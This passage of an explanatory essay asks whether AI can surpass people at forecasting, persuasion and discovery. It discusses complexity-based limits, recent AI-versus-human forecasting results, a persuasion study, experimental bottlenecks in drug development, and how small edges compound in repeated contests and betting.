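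Ordinary participants therefore had considerable room to improve, but the superforecasters may not have. Their score had improved to 0.07 by the end of the second year, though we can't compare the two years directly because the questions are easier in some years than in others. According to Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner, the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away.

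Sotala expects machines could go further because people can keep track of so little at once. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps. An AI could follow many more, and it could research each part of a question in a separate process. Sotala guessed well how AI forecasters would work. When Scott Alexander tried a system from the company FutureSearch for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites within two minutes.

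It is less clear how much the extra factors would help. Sotala thinks the superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other people, and infers that considering slightly more can bring a large gain. But perhaps the superforecasters weighed the same factors better, in which case a machine that considered thousands might gain little from most of them.

He concludes that no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility, but that an AI could still adapt to events faster than people can. A chess player wins by choosing better moves as the position changes, without foreseeing the whole game. Likewise, a mind that revises its plan every day may need good forecasts for only the next few days. This helps only if earlier decisions can be changed, and the site of a dam can't be changed once the dam is built.

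### Problems that grow too fast to solve exactly

Another argument for a cap comes from *computational complexity*, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. For every known method that always finds the shortest route, the work can grow exponentially with the number of cities, so a much faster computer can handle only a few more cities in the same time.

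The technologist Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. Suppose that designing a mind takes work proportional to the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could do twice the work, so it could design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as its designers, which is only about 70% of its own level. More generally, if most important problems are this hard, a much better mind will solve only slightly larger problems and get only slightly better results.

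Branwen answers that an AI that wanted another mind as good as itself could copy itself. Naam also holds the amount of computing constant, although a capable AI could probably obtain more. Branwen's broader objection is that complexity theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Researchers have found the shortest possible route through as many as 85,900 locations. For a list of 1,904,711 of the world's cities and towns, they have found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one, which would be an extra 474 metres at most on a 1,000-kilometre delivery route.

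The theory also ignores *constant factors*, such as the speed of the machine. The work can grow equally fast for two systems even if one solves a problem in a second and the other takes a year. Branwen adds that diminishing returns needn't make the total difference small. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat and surely isn't 113 times as good at most of the things a cat does, but the difference was enough for people to reach the moon.

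A clever mind can sometimes avoid a hard problem. Trying every 128-bit encryption key at a billion billion keys per second would take about ten trillion years. But as Branwen describes, America's National Security Agency has read protected messages by bugging computers intercepted in the post, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software. An AI could do the same without any breakthrough in mathematics.

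These replies defeat the general argument from complexity, but the delivery route example supports a weaker version of it. If a quick method already comes within 0.05% of the best route, no mind can save more than 0.05% by finding a better one. A smarter mind might save more by asking whether the lorry needs to make the journey.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a superintelligent species. They accept that machines can far surpass people at chess, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like that. They make a more specific, testable claim about forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and about persuading people to act against their own interests. In both, they say, much of the error is irreducible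 and people are already close to the limit. In terms of the Brier formula, they claim that the second term is already small for good human forecasters.

They predict only that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" people, not that it will do worse. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they compare AI with trained people, "particularly teams of humans", and especially teams with simple automated tools. An AI that forecasts better than a typical person, or even an expert working alone, therefore doesn't refute their prediction.

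### AI against the best human forecasters

In February 2026 people were still better forecasters than AI models. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, had just launched a regular comparison of the two and projected that AI would pass its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity on ForecastBench with skilled human forecasters, whom Hindustan Times calls superforecasters. The benchmark uses a changing set of questions about future events. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "parity" means the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written only a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete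 with the best people.

On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, hundreds entered, and AIs also came second and fifth. The questions covered a wide variety of events, including whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction.

The win is weaker evidence than it looks. If half the entrants had been AIs and all entrants had been equally skilled, an AI would have won half the time, and AIs would have taken at least three of the top five places half the time. If only one entrant in twenty was an AI, the result would be much more impressive. Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict contests between people and machines. The cup also didn't test AIs against a trained team with its own tools, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor proposed.

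So far, these results don't refute their prediction about forecasting. We would expect parity if people and machines had both reached the same limit, but we would also see it for a while if machines were on their way past us. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, describes the predictions as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", and for forecasting, "soon-to-be falsified" is the fairer description.

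AI forecasters still seem to have room to improve. According to Telling the Future, they can't always read web pages that people can, and they sometimes miss connections or trust their own reasoning too much. If they match the best human forecasters despite these faults, fixing the faults should put them ahead. Their main advantage is that in half an hour they can do research that would take a person a week, so they can find historical precedents for almost every part of a question where a person would have to guess.

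Most of the evidence also concerns questions about whether something will happen. Governments and companies often need answers to conditional questions, such as how a new tax would affect unemployment if parliament passed it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse. Experts there thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions, although it had equalled or beaten top people on ordinary ones.

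### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence on persuasion gives much less support to the idea that people are near the limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The plans were registered in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers, debaters from world championships, and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament.

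The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a British fundraising company to raise real donations for Save the Children, and was more than three times as effective.

The AI's advantage seemed to come from giving people more information, faster. Coached experts could match it when it was held to human speed and message length. The AI may therefore be no better than a coached expert at choosing what to say in a given number of words. But a campaign that wants votes or donations has no reason to slow its AI down, so speed gives it an advantage in results even if the arguments are no better.

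Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving to charity costs money, but many donors are glad to have given, and someone who changes their mind about a political issue may be no worse off. Convincing a person to hand over their savings to a swindler could be much harder, and AI's advantage might be smaller there. All the conversations were in writing, where a person can't use tone of voice or a friendly face. The experiments therefore don't settle the prediction, but they undermine the reason for it, because trained people were evidently not close to the limit of persuasion in text.

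### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Slow experiments limit how soon a mind can get an answer, as well as how good the answer can be. In The Technium, Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell.

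Kelly also considers whether a computer could simulate the experiments. He answers that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that someone then has to check it against reality, at reality's pace. He accepts that AI will significantly speed up discovery, but rejects the idea that a superintelligence would solve major problems in a day.

He is right that some facts aren't in any library, but he underestimates what a mind can get out of existing data. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described the effects of fish oil on the blood and another described blood problems in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold cuts off circulation to the fingers. From this reading, Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, an idea that researchers in neither field had published. It took a trial to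 test the idea, and a small one in 1989 supported it for one form of the condition.

Better minds can also choose better experiments. Suppose that one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, and that each test takes a week. A researcher who tests them one at a time will need about 512 tests on average, or almost ten years. A cleverer researcher mixes half of the remaining compounds together and tests the mixture, which halves the possibilities each time. This takes ten weeks, provided that the compounds don't interfere with one another. With enough dishes, a laboratory could test every compound separately in one week, but choosing tests more cleverly can't shorten that week, because the bacteria need that long to grow.

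Drug development gives an idea of how much the slow steps matter. In 2016 the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues examined 106 drugs from ten companies. On average, about 31 months passed between making a compound and first testing it in people, and another 97 months before approval. If better thinking eliminated the first stage, the total would fall from 128 months to 97, so a new drug would arrive only 1.3 times as fast.

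However, DiMasi and colleagues estimated that fewer than 12% of drugs that enter human trials are eventually approved. If a better mind could choose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce more than four times as many drugs. Slow trials therefore limit how quickly each drug arrives much more than how many drugs research can produce. Regulatory review, which took about 16 of the 97 months, also isn't a physical limit, and governments could shorten it.

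Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a broader guess in 2024. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel laureates, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expected them to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, a speed-up of about ten times. If he is right, experiments and other obstacles would keep progress from speeding up nearly as much as thinking, but it would still be very fast. The figure is only his judgment, and his company benefits when people expect a lot from AI.

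### Small advantages in repeated contests

When people are close to a limit, a better mind can add little in absolute terms. But in a contest, what matters is who does better, and a slight edge can decide the outcome if there are enough rounds. Suppose that one side has a 51% chance of winning each round, and that the rounds are independent:

| Rounds | Chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
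| 101 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 74% |
| 10,001 | 98% |

With a larger edge, far fewer rounds are enough. Branwen calculates from Elo ratings that the best chess program of 2016 could expect to score 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that score is treated as its chance of winning each game, although part of it would come from draws, the program would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Branwen also gives the example of a shipping company that cuts the last 1% or 2% from its costs. Its customers would hardly notice, but its rivals would if profit margins in the business were only a few per cent.

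Betting shows the difference between absolute and competitive payoffs most clearly. If a market prices each of a long series of events at 50%, and a trader knows that each has a 55% chance, the trader's expected Brier score is 0.495, 1% better than the market's 0.5. That improvement would be almost useless to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But if the trader bets a tenth of their money at even odds each time, the money will typically grow by about 0.5% per bet. After roughly 2,200 bets, the trader will typically have more than 50,000 times the starting amount, as long as the bets stay too small to move the price.

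Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, according to the report. FutureSearch has made 6% on $100,000 since June. Another founder told Astral Codex Ten that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. These results come from companies that sell forecasts, and we hear less about traders who used AI and lost. The profits suggest that some AI systems can beat market prices, but not that they can beat a trained team.

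An edge of this kind lasts only while rivals lack it. Preseen's other founder predicts in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets, so people without expensive tools will no longer be able to make money there. If that happens, the systems will mostly be betting against one another. The winner may be the one that forecasts slightly better than the rest, even if none can predict much further ahead than the best people could.
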